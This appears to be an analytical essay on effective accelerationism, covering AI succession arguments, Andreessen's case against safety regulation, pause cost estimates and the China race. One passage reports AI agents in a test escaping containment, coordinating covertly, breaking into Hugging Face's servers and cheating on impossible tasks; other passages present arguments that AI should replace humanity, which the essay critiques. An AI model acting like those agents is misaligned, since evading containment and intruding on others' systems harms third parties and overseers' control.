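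So the fair comparison is between imperfect markets and imperfect governments, and the result varies by case. Leaded gasoline is a case for regulation. Drivers couldn't see the damage, and refiners profited from selling the fuel. After the American government phased it out, lead levels in children's blood fell sharply.

Hayek acknowledged such cases in *The Road to Serfdom*, where he wrote that prices fail to capture harms like factory smoke and deforestation, and that limits on poisonous substances are compatible with competition. His argument about knowledge is more useful for deciding how to regulate than whether to. If the government taxes each ton of pollution, it has to estimate only one number, and each factory can use its own knowledge to find the cheapest way to pollute less. Officials would need to know far more to choose which filter every factory must install.

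### The "economic alignment problem"

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) reject the techno-capital machine's goal of growth as well as its methods. They are post-growth economists, who think rich countries should stop pursuing economic growth and focus on meeting everyone's needs within environmental limits. They argue that AI developed in an economy that rewards endless growth will probably pursue growth too, to people's harm. They worry most about e/acc's "blind faith in markets" to guide technology.

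Their environmental argument uses the same mechanism as Andreessen's, in which falling prices free up money for more consumption. He welcomes the extra consumption, but they expect it to cancel the savings from more efficient technology, which they call the rebound effect. They propose taxes on environmental damage, caps on energy and computing, and shared governance of AI as a commons. A cap would stop the rebound, while greater efficiency alone may not. But they don't test their larger claim, that AI would be much less dangerous in a post-growth economy. They also say that accelerationists completely neglect social innovation, but this overlooks the founders' interest in new kinds of state.

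O'Neill and colleagues' boldest suggestion is that AGI might remove the computational obstacle to central planning. Governments could then provide goods according to need, and citizens would vote on options the AI had worked out. But Hayek's objection to central planning was only partly about computation. Some of the knowledge he had in mind doesn't exist until somebody opens a shop or tries an invention, so no computer can collect it beforehand.

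Still, an AI that dealt with a billion people every day would know far more about local circumstances than any ministry did in 1945. It also wouldn't be limited to models simple enough for a human to understand, and that limit was the founders' reason for thinking that even total surveillance would fail. If AI becomes as capable as e/acc's supporters hope, their argument from complexity gets weaker. They would have to rely more on their other objection to hierarchies, that everything goes wrong if the people at the top are corrupt. That objection applies equally to a company that controls such an AI.

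## Whether AI should succeed humanity

An AI that could run an economy better than markets do might not need people to help run it. Writers on the subject use "succession" for the replacement of humans by AI as the leading form of intelligence. Arguments about succession often mix up four positions:

- AI will replace humans, whether or not anyone wants it to.
- Replacement would be no great loss.
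- People should hasten it.
- Humans should merge with machines, or spread through space alongside them.

People combine these in very different ways. Yudkowsky thinks AI will probably replace humans and considers this a catastrophe. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, described a quieter route to replacement in a Harvard lecture in late 2026, *The Silent Consensus*. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and manufacture goods better than human competitors can, even competitors who use AI themselves. Managers would only slow the company down, so competition would push them to give up control. If this happened everywhere, markets might come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people. Ball thinks many people in the industry expect something like this but rarely say so, and he doesn't consider it a positive vision.

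### Where e/acc's founders stand

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* comes close to saying that people should hasten their own replacement. Jezos calls himself a post-humanist in it, meaning someone who wants intelligent life to develop beyond the human form. The *Notes* argue that consciousness can reach the stars only if people transfer it to "non-biological substrates", meaning materials other than neurons that a mind could run on, such as silicon. They recommend working directly on the technology for this transfer. But they attribute post-humanism only to "parts of e/acc" and never say that humans should die out, and the transfer could include the minds of people now alive.

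Verdon sounded more reassuring under his own name than on his Jezos account. In 2023 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that humans would most likely augment themselves with AI, and that these augmented humans would coexist with AI with no tie to biology. He conceded that "we may dilute ourselves", since many workers would be machines. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a Jezos post in which he mocked rivals for building a god "in the human image" and promised a conduit for the "thermodynamic god that created us".

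In 2026 Hsu asked Verdon what he would tell someone who is attached to their "ape body" and thinks nothing could make up for the end of humanity. Verdon said he understood, because evolution favors creatures that want to pass on their genes. He expects humans who stay as they are to gradually lose out and die off, while others change their genes quickly, perhaps with AI's guidance, or merge with machines through wearable devices and implants. He also expects purely synthetic minds to exist, and said he was "at peace with all these paths". He hoped for symbiosis, in which neither humans nor AIs live as parasites on the other.

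Verdon predicts that unmodified humans will disappear, doesn't seem very troubled by this, and hopes that modified ones will flourish. Garry Tan, by contrast, insists that e/acc means abundance for humans. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, ignored this range of views when he said that effective altruists and e/acc supporters differ only over whether "humanity getting wiped out is a problem". His remark, quoted on Language Log, is unfair to Tan and presumably to most people who put "e/acc" in their profiles.

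Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) also slightly overstates Verdon's position. It describes him as wanting advanced AI as fast as possible "even at the expense of humanity", and quotes his line about having no particular allegiance to biology. Having no particular allegiance to biology is a weaker position than being willing to sacrifice people.

### The argument for leaving biology behind

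The case in the *Notes* has three premises:

1. Intelligence and consciousness are what matter, whatever they run on.
2. To survive and grow, they must spread beyond Earth, which requires leaving biology.
3. The machine minds that win the competition will be conscious, because unconscious ones would be at a disadvantage.

If all three are true, helping intelligence move into machines is one of the best things anyone can do.

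The first premise depends on substrate-independence, the idea that a mind could run on something other than a brain. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon who replaces a patient's brain bit by bit with a computer simulation. The patient is awake throughout and never notices a change. Many philosophers and scientists find such cases persuasive. Skeptics like the philosopher John Searle reply that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, and a simulated brain might likewise have no experiences.

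But even if the surgery worked, it would show only that a silicon mind could matter as much as a human one. A doctor who values all her patients equally doesn't let one die to free the bed for another. Someone with no bias toward biology should object to killing humans as much as to destroying conscious machines.

The second premise is plausible for travel between stars. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light-years away, so a ship moving at 1 percent of the speed of light would need 420 years to reach it. A machine could switch itself off for the journey, but a human crew would have to raise about fifteen generations on board. That is a reason to send machines, as people did with the Voyager probes, but not for everyone else to leave biology. By 2026 Verdon was more interested in biology. He told Hsu that the biological substrate was "totally underexplored", since a human brain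 runs on 20 watts, and suggested engineering people's genes for life on Mars.

### A civilization in which nobody feels anything

The third premise is the most important, because the *Notes* use it to dismiss an alarming possibility. Machines might replace humans, master physics and capture the whole output of the Sun, which would make them a Type II civilization on the Kardashev scale, without having any experiences. Nothing would go well or badly for anyone in such a society, which Nick Bostrom called a "Disneyland without children" in 2014.

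The *Notes* say there is "no need to worry" about these "zombie" minds, because conscious ones would outcompete them. Their only support is an earlier suggestion that consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold, in a "simple phase transition", like water freezing. If that is right, highly intelligent zombies can't exist, so conscious minds would have none to compete with. If it is wrong, and a zombie can do everything a conscious mind can, competition wouldn't favor the conscious mind, because feelings affect selection only if they change behavior.

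The argument therefore depends on consciousness providing some useful ability that machines can't get more efficiently in another way. Animals offer some evidence for this, since consciousness presumably evolved because it helped them with something, perhaps learning or handling unfamiliar situations. But evolution had only living tissue to work with, and machines may be able to get the same ability without consciousness, just as airliners fly without flapping their wings.

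Feelings could even be a handicap. Suppose two populations of machines start out equal in size. One reinvests everything it earns and grows by 10 percent a year. The other spends a little of its earnings on music and rest, which its members enjoy, and grows by 9.5 percent. The first population is about 1.6 times as large as the second after a century, and about 95 times as large after a thousand years. The growth rates are invented, but any lasting difference would eventually have the same effect. Bostrom raised this worry in 2004, arguing that unrestrained evolution might eliminate the activities that make life worth living if they use more resources than they bring in.

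Selection favors whatever leaves more copies of itself, which can be something valuable or something harmful, like a virus. An e/acc supporter could correctly reply that competition has produced love, music and mathematics so far. But it produced them in animals that had to cooperate and raise children, and machines that copy themselves may not have to do either.

Verdon later told Fridman that e/acc values "the preciousness of consciousness", but he told Hsu that suffering is "not even an objective thing" from the standpoint of physics, and that pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of a creature's chances of persisting. The zombie civilization does as well as one full of happy people by his preferred measures, energy use and persistence. To call it worse, Verdon would have to agree with effective altruists that experiences matter in themselves.

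### Wolves, dogs and Neanderthals

On the podcast, Fridman asked Verdon about AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favors AIs over humans and could lead to human extinction. Verdon agreed that AI development is an evolutionary process but said that customers do the selecting, since companies keep running the models that people find useful, much as people turned wolves into dogs. He also doubted that AI alone would outcompete humans who work with AI.

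The comparison with dogs describes today's market fairly well. But people could breed wolves into dogs because people had more power. If AIs end up deciding which AIs to build and run, humans will no longer be the breeders. In Ball's imagined company, people working with AI lose to AI alone. Something similar has already happened in chess. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a strong player working with a computer could improve on the computer's play. Today's programs are so strong that a human partner adds little.

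The *Notes* also argue from evolution that human civilization would never have emerged if every species among our ancestors had feared its own "evolutionary forks". That is probably true, but the argument considers only the lineages that survived. Neanderthals disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans' arrival in Europe, so they would have had reason to fear that fork.

### Moravec, Page and Sutton

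The idea that humanity should welcome its successors predates e/acc. Moravec called future robots humanity's "mind children". In a 1999 book, he wrote that people should give the robots every advantage and "bow out" when no longer able to contribute. He compared this to parents retiring and leaving the business to their children, and he expected the robots to carry on human culture.

Vox recounts that Google co-founder Larry Page, in a private argument in 2015, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. The story comes from Musk and the physicist Max Tegmark, who wrote about the argument in 2017. Musk later helped found OpenAI as a rival to Google, so he had a motive to make Page sound alarming. Still, the word fits the view Tegmark attributes to Page, that preferring humans to digital minds is a prejudice like preferring one's own race.

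The most distinguished defender of succession is Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error. He received the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, in 2025. Later that year, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no government or organization speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. Sutton concludes that succession, either to AI or to augmented humans, is inevitable.

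The last step is doubtful when applied to people, since physicists rarely run countries. It is more convincing for a superintelligence, which would differ from humans far more than humans differ from each other. The first step isn't decisive either, because governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer despite having no common view on how to run the world.

Sutton also thinks people should welcome the outcome. In *The future of AI*, he calls AI the inevitable next big step in the universe's development and recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts a Wall Street Journal essay in which he compares AIs to children and asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who misbehaves. Asked in the essay whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered, "I don't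 think there's anything sacred about human DNA." But the usual objection to being killed isn't about DNA, and parents who gladly let a child become independent would still object if the child murdered them.

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that AIs are literally our descendants, because in the general theory of selection something's descendants are whatever it causes that resembles it and shares its tendency to spread. AIs inherit human culture, which has driven most human change for hundreds of thousands of years. He admits that his definition also covers pebbles that someone kicks into other pebbles, so he adds tests for which descendants deserve indulgence. One test is that they do little harm to other descendants, which an AI that killed people's children would badly fail.

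Sutton is politically the closest to e/acc, since he also prefers "decentralized cooperation" to central control based on fear. But none of these thinkers relies on Verdon's thermodynamics or measures success by energy use. E/acc added both ideas, along with a campaign for faster technological development.

### The "worthy successor"

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, says the goal of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. About 100 guests attended his symposium on the idea in San Francisco in 2025, according to a Wired article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended a second symposium in New York that September.

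Faggella and Verdon both talk about keeping consciousness going, but Faggella's idea of a worthy successor gives a better reason for caution. An AI can fail to be worthy, so someone who accepts his idea should want to examine the candidates before giving them power, whereas Verdon would let competition choose among them.

At drinks after the New York event, Vox's reporter met a researcher from a major AI company who did not mind if humans died out. He said the human spirit would live on in AIs because they had been trained on human writing. Verdon similarly tells Hsu that people want to maximize their "mutual information" with the future. Mutual information measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. A machine that had memorized every book would still hold a great deal of information about humanity after the last human had died, which suggests that mutual information isn't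 what most people hope will survive.

Vox calls successionism "highly influential", but an invitation-only event is weak evidence for that. The journalist Jasmine Sun gave a more measured account in a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. She found belief in a worthy successor among people building advanced AI, but also optimism about humanity's future and the conviction that nobody can stop the technology.

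By late 2026, the heads of the AI laboratories were involved in a related dispute over "handoverism", the idea of planning to let AIs take charge. *Being Against Handoverism*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, relays an Axios report that executives were attacking a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, disavowed the idea. Mowshowitz also dislikes handing over control, but thinks the laboratories have no better plan other than not building superintelligence. People can support a handover because they think it is the safest option for humans, without believing that humans don't matter.

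### Merging, refusing and staying in control

Ellen Huet of Bloomberg found some of e/acc's ideas deeply unsettling, especially Verdon's post-humanism and the prospect that natural selection would make AI the dominant species. Torres has long argued that Silicon Valley's posthuman utopias would push our species aside or eliminate it. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* applies this argument to merging with AI, which Altman called "probably our best-case scenario" in a 2017 essay. If everyone became a digital mind, the article argues, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* raises the practical question of who would own the computers that uploaded people ran on.

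Verdon's best reply is that nobody can keep humanity as it is. He told Hsu that human genes would drift even if people shut down every machine, so it isn't clear what preserving the species would mean. Vox's reporter, who rejects successionism, also accepts that humans won't look the same in a million years. But most of the objections are about humanity losing a competition it never agreed to enter, rather than changing slowly through its members' choices.

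Much therefore depends on whether people could refuse to merge and still live well. Verdon's slogan is "accelerate or die", and he thinks accelerationists are more likely to pass on their genes. Hsu joked that anyone who disagrees can join the Amish. The Amish are a good counterexample to Verdon's claim, because they reject much modern technology and their population doubles about every twenty years, while birth rates in most rich countries are too low to replace the population. But the Amish rely on a technological society to defend and tolerate them, and nobody knows whether powerful AIs would be as tolerant.

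Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares much of e/acc's optimism about technology but makes an exception for superintelligent AI. In a 2023 essay he warned that it could displace humans as the planet's dominant species, and that even a kind AI might keep them as little more than pets. He was open to merging with AI through brain-computer interfaces so that people could keep the power to decide. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", which would offer safety and coordination without taking away individual freedom.

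Verdon told Fridman that Buterin was looking for a middle ground between e/acc and AI safety, and conceded that the real optimum is "always somewhere in the middle". He still wanted e/acc to keep pushing for speed, to balance the people pushing for restraint. But Buterin worries about who makes decisions once AI is more capable than people, and a compromise on speed could still leave humans as pets.

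## The case against AI safety and regulation

Someone can support e/acc without having any view on whether machines should replace people, just by thinking that AI's dangers are small and that the proposed protections would do more harm. Andreessen (2023) makes the fullest version of this case in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June, four months before his manifesto. He considers five fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He accepts only the last. E/acc's founders reach similar conclusions in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, but some of their reasons conflict with his.

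### Toasters and agents

Andreessen calls the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", a mistake about what kind of thing AI is. He argues that evolution shaped animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, so it has no goals and won't come alive "any more than your toaster will". He adds that the fear isn't scientific, because the people who hold it don't offer a testable hypothesis or explain how to recognize a danger zone. He also questions their motives, describing some as paid to worry and others as members of an apocalypse cult.

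A system can pursue a goal without being alive, as a chess program does when it plays to win. People who work on alignment worry that a very capable system, trained to achieve a goal, will find a way to do it that its developers would have forbidden if they had thought of it. Andreessen doesn't discuss this worry. In margin notes on Andreessen's essay, the critic Alan Jacobs points out that Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor of infinite compassion and then, a few pages later, insists that AI is only code. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he thinks Andreessen called his opponents names instead of answering them.

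E/acc's founders can't argue that AI is an ordinary machine, like a toaster, because their *Notes* treat it as part of evolution. The *Notes* predict that higher forms of intelligence will be "naturally statistically favored" because they are better at gathering resources. Yudkowsky could accept most of this. E/acc's supporters therefore have two incompatible reasons for staying calm about AI: that it is an ordinary machine, and that it is the next stage of life.

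Andreessen's demand for something testable was reasonable in 2023, but more evidence was available by 2026. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, were taking a cybersecurity test in a closed environment. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* describes how they turned an internal software store into a message board, coordinated with one another and looked for a way onto the internet. Without being ordered to, they then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and ran code on 41 of its machines. OpenAI blamed misaligned behavior and later notified more than 100 organizations that its models might have affected them. Google, Meta and Anthropic also admitted break-ins, but attributed them to test environments that people had mistakenly left connected to the internet. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks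 with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a European Commission official said such incidents show why developers need to monitor their systems.

These incidents are strong evidence against the claim that people control AI as they control a toaster. OpenAI's agents got around restrictions the company had built to contain them. But they were trying to finish their assigned tasks, and nothing suggests they wanted to hurt anyone. The incidents also don't show that a more capable system would cause human extinction. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* says the companies put much of the blame on small operational mistakes and on impossible tasks that led the agents to cheat. An e/acc supporter could fairly answer that engineers fix problems like these all the time.

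The founders' official position is roughly that e/acc accepts safety work as long as fear doesn't determine the pace of AI development. In a statement quoted in The New Atlantis, Bayeslord said nobody should claim that e/acc opposes work on alignment, because "we think reliability engineering is valuable work." The same statement also expressed a wish for "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose."

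But the phrase "reliability engineering" leaves out part of the problem. Reliability engineers make a product do its job more consistently, and they learn from each failure. This works for elevators and chatbots, but less well if a single failure could be final or if a system behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. An agent that breaks into another company to complete its task is, in one sense, very reliable. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, used to expect that alignment would "just fall out" as AI improved, but no longer believed this by autumn 2026, according to an interview quoted in podcast notes by Liron Shapira, who shares Yudkowsky's fears.

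### Whether many AIs would keep each other in check

The founders also argue that, even if AI is dangerous, thousands of systems with different owners would be safer than one or two licensed ones. They distrust hierarchies because everything fails if the top fails, and they see the same weakness in relying on one or two AI systems. With thousands of systems, others would be used against a bad one. Andreessen similarly argues that whatever makes AI useful to criminals also makes it useful to the people who stop them. He wants governments and companies to use AI for cyberdefense and biological defense, and he proposes cryptographic signatures to counter fake videos by proving which ones are real.

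The argument depends on AI systems restraining each other rather than helping each other. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face helped each other, coordinating through their message board. OpenAI didn't stop them in time either. According to Tom's Guide, the company admitted that early warning signs in the preceding weeks could have triggered a faster response.

However, those agents all belonged to one company and were taking part in the same test, whereas e/acc is counting on rivals. A bank's AI has a reason to expose a thief's AI, and teammates don't have that reason. The break-in shows that adding more agents doesn't produce safety by itself, but it doesn't show what happens when the agents' owners want each other to fail. Later events give e/acc some support. ITPro relays a Reuters finding, based on the work of six independent investigators, that OpenAI's agents had left messages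 for each other on ten more websites. Outsiders therefore noticed things that OpenAI had not yet reported, although they were people rather than rival AIs.

Defense is also much easier in some fields than in others. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can protect millions of people from a new disease that quickly. If AI made it easy to design a dangerous virus, each additional person with access would add to the risk, and a well-meaning majority could not cancel it out.

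### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen is more persuasive on regulatory capture. He borrows an economists' story about Prohibition, in which Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers got rich from the ban. In his version, the Baptists are people who really fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect them from startups and open-source rivals. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed it after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but those banks are now much bigger.

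Altman was a plausible suspect. A few weeks earlier, he had suggested to the Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models. If a license cost $10 million in legal fees and paperwork, OpenAI would hardly notice, but a startup with five employees would close.

How well the argument works depends on the rule. Bootleggers profit only if they can keep selling while others can't. Licensing might allow that, but the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed would have stopped the leading laboratories and let everyone else catch up. It could still have helped a latecomer such as Musk, who signed the institute's letter and launched his own AI company a few months later. Legislators can also exempt small firms from a rule. Even the banking example is weaker than it looks, because Dodd-Frank was also meant to make large banks safer, and they now hold considerably more capital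 against losses than in 2008.

Questioning people's motives doesn't help much in deciding who is right. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, so by his own test he could be a bootlegger too, opposing regulation because he would profit. Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen gave as evidence that universities pay people to attack AI, and it led to a Stanford report that found many benefits as well as some reasons for concern.

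Andreessen also worries that regulation will lead to state control. He says that once officials have a way to restrict terrible content, they and activists will keep extending it, as he believes they did on social media. He thinks AI will matter more than social media because it will be the "control layer for everything in the world". This concern is serious because a government that could quietly adjust the AI most people consult would have less need for censors.

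Andreessen's argument treats alignment as a form of speech policing. Researchers who feared extinction were using the term "alignment" years before he wrote, though he attributes it to people who worry about hate speech and misinformation. A legislature can require companies to test whether a model escapes their control without regulating its output on politics. Andreessen also concedes that every country already bans some content. If such bans led to broad censorship as readily as he says, every democracy would have reached that point long ago.

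He also says that stopping AI would take a world government that monitored every computer, because AI is only "math and code". But developers train the largest models on many thousands of specialized chips in enormous data centers, which inspectors could find. Enforcement would get harder over time, though, as better methods let people do more with fewer chips. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists many ways a pause could backfire. In one, enforcement pushes the world toward totalitarianism. In another, the pause holds until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, and after that nobody can govern them.

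### Open-source models

One way to prevent a few companies or officials from controlling AI is to give everyone a copy. Andreessen wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI. He argues that it lets students learn how AI works, gives people access whether or not they have money, and keeps big companies honest. A company can't withdraw or secretly change a model that someone runs on their own computer.

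Andreessen thinks existing law can deal with the misuse of AI. Hacking, theft, terrorism and making bioweapons are already crimes, and if somebody invents a new bad use, governments can ban it. This is sensible for fraud, where the police can catch the fraudster and a court can order repayment. It is much less reassuring for a bioweapon, since punishing the maker wouldn't undo the deaths, and the threat of punishment may not deter terrorists who expect to die.

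Developers also can't recall a model after they publish its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Users can often remove its safeguards with a little extra training. Before publishing, developers therefore have to judge what malicious users might do with the model, and the answer can differ between models. Most models pass this test easily because they add little to what people can already find, but Andreessen's rule makes no exception for those that fail.

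Open source spreads power less evenly than its supporters hope. A student can download the largest open models but, unlike a government, may not be able to afford the hardware to run them. Publishing models freely also conflicts with Andreessen's wish to stay ahead of China, because Chinese laboratories can download American models. He would probably reply that American models spread American influence, and he wants Western AI to dominate even inside China.

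### What a year of delay costs

Andreessen wrote in his manifesto that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that deaths AI would have prevented, had it been allowed to exist, are "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) responded by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine, and what he thought about the lives AI might end. The number of deaths can be estimated in both cases.

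Suppose a year's delay costs L lives and lowers the probability of human extinction by Δp. If N people are alive, the delay saves Δp × N lives on average, so it breaks even when

Δp = L / N

With a cost of one million lives and a population of 8 billion, Δp is 1/8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. A higher cost raises the bar in proportion:

| Lives lost to a year's delay | Reduction in extinction risk needed to break even |
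|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.00125 percentage points |
| 1 million | 0.0125 percentage points |
| 10 million | 0.125 percentage points |
| 62 million | 0.78 percentage points |

The last row uses Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day from all causes, and assumes that AI would prevent all of them from the day it arrived. Even then, a delay that cut the risk by one percentage point would be worthwhile.

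The argument for haste can still succeed in two ways. If the total risk of extinction is below one in 8,000, a year's delay that causes a million deaths would save fewer lives than that on average, even if it eliminated the risk. If the risk is 1 percent, the delay only has to remove an eightieth of it to save as many lives as it loses, and at 10 percent, an eight-hundredth. Someone who accepts a risk of that size has to argue that waiting would barely reduce it or would increase it.

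Despite his earlier work on existential risk, Bostrom now presents the most careful argument for moving fairly fast. He compares building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

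(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure supports e/acc less than it appears to, because it compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. When Bostrom allows people to wait while safety research lowers the risk, the best delay is often several years. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, since researchers learn most when they can study the real system. The model also overstates the harm of short delays. It gives everyone a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number.

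In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds Bostrom's approach alarming. He objects that it leaves out future generations, ignores what people prefer and never mentions consent. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1 percent chance of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom might answer that delay also imposes a risk on people who haven't agreed to it. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from haste.

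Bostrom (2026) deliberately set future generations aside, and including them changes the result enormously. Bostrom (2003) estimated that for a utilitarian who counts them, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. E/acc's founders say they want consciousness to spread through the universe, so their own values should put them closer to Bostrom's 2003 position than to his 2026 one.

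The effect of a pause on risk depends on when it happens and what people do with the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses when its AI system is already somewhat dangerous. If the laboratory learns nothing and its computing power stays the same, the pause only prolongs the danger. If computing power keeps growing, the laboratory can move through the later stages faster when it resumes, so an early pause lowers the total risk, but one that starts after about month 13 raises it. The result assumes that doubling the speed of progress no more than doubles the danger per month. If speed is riskier than that, the rush after a pause could do more harm than the pause prevents.

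Some of the best evidence for the benefits that delay would postpone comes from breast cancer screening. In January 2026, The Lancet published a randomized Swedish trial of about 106,000 women by Gommers and colleagues. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant.

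Andreessen is right that slow adoption of AI can hurt people. But the trial measured detection, not deaths, so it can't be used to estimate L. The software only reads images, and the trial began before ChatGPT existed, so a pause on the most powerful general models would not have taken the software away from anyone. Supporters of e/acc could reply that general models now also help with medical research, which a pause would slow down. That is a fair point, although Bostrom expects even systems close to AGI to reduce deaths slowly, because new treatments must go through clinical trials.

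Andreessen has become more cautious about timing. According to the summary of a16z's April 2026 podcast *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs*, he thinks change will come more slowly than either utopians or doomers expect, because the world's 8 billion people are messy. If hospitals and regulators take years to adopt a new system, a year's delay in building it will probably cause fewer deaths than his manifesto implied.

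### The race with China

Andreessen says the greatest risk is that China will dominate AI. He argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a tool for controlling populations and intends to export this form of control through its networks, loans and apps. He thinks a pause in the West would give China time to take the lead. Borrowing Ronald Reagan's Cold War slogan, "We win, they lose," he wants American companies, scientists and government to work together to win.

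This is a strong argument against a long unilateral pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If the leader pauses alone, the follower overtakes it after about 12 months. That figure is largely an assumption built into the model. On that assumption, a leader could pause alone for six months without losing its place, but not for two years.

The argument is much weaker against a pause that both countries observe. Bostrom warns that one side might cheat in secret, or that accusations of cheating might lead to conflict. Andreessen doesn't weigh these obstacles, because his essay never considers an agreement with China. Racing is also dangerous, because if Chinese leaders reason as he does, each country's effort gives the other a reason to hurry and skip tests.

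The race argument also assumes that the winner will control what it builds. If the first superintelligence escapes its developers' control, it won't matter much which country built it. Someone who is confident about alignment can reasonably prioritize beating China, but the need to beat China is not a reason to be confident about alignment.

Reagan's record is more mixed than the slogan. In 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites. Software is easier to hide than a missile, but the largest models are trained in huge data centers that give off a lot of heat and are visible from space.

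## Memes, insults and public debates

Most people who encountered e/acc probably saw a joke or a profile tag long before they read anything about thermodynamics. Verdon wanted a viral movement and, as Studio Dirt reported, he blamed algorithms for the intensity of the Jezos persona. If so, the audience helped shape the persona, because the posts that provoked people were the ones that spread. E/acc supporters admire this kind of selection in markets, but the posts that spread best may be false or unfair.

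### The tag, the names and the insults

Supporters add "e/acc" to their display names, so readers see it on all their posts, whatever the subject. They don't have to join anything or agree to a text. The New Atlantis lists several technology figures whose attention e/acc had caught, including Andreessen, Tan, the science investor Jim O'Neill and co-founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom. Some of them used the tag to show solidarity.

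Because adding the e/acc tag takes so little effort, it is weak evidence of what a person believes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Beff Jezos favors growth even if it probably kills everyone. In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* (Mowshowitz, 2023), he mentions surveys in which only about 15 percent of people with the tag endorsed that position.

The founder's pseudonym, Beff Jezos, swaps the initials of Jeff Bezos, who started Amazon, and his handles added "Based", internet slang for someone who doesn't care what others think. The name lets an anonymous engineer imitate a billionaire's swagger and mock it at the same time. It also puts critics at a disadvantage, because it's hard to sound dignified while using it.

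The insults are more effective than they look. If someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, people can dispute the estimate, but calling that person a "doomer" dismisses it as gloominess. "Decel" lumps together people as different as a researcher who wants a six-month pause on the largest models and an environmentalist who wants a smaller economy. Asparouhova adds a third kind of decel, the employee of a big technology company who chases promotions instead of making history.

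Slogans like "accelerate or die" present only two positions. Jezos said the old culture war was between left and right, but now "acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death." This leaves out people who want cheap nuclear power and faster drug approvals but slower work on superintelligence.

### How three of the posts work

On 19 June 2022 a user called Andrej presented a flag for e/acc with the same design as the Chinese flag, in a post that Know Your Meme preserves. The red stood for "(the red shift of) unstoppable progress", the four small stars for technology, market, alignment and "poasting", and the big star for the singularity. The post mocks e/acc by giving a movement that favours free markets a communist emblem and by counting posting on Twitter among its ideals. But supporters could enjoy the joke too, and a movement seems harmless when it laughs at its own grandeur.

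A post of 30 January 2023, which got 417,400 views, was labelled an "E/acc shitpost" by its author but is closer to propaganda. One caption reads "Nooooo we must reduce our energy consumption or we'll all die", and the response is "WEEEE", along with a promise that human ingenuity can invent a world of abundance. The post works by giving the worry to a whining character whom no viewer wants to be, and it doesn't address whether energy use does any harm.

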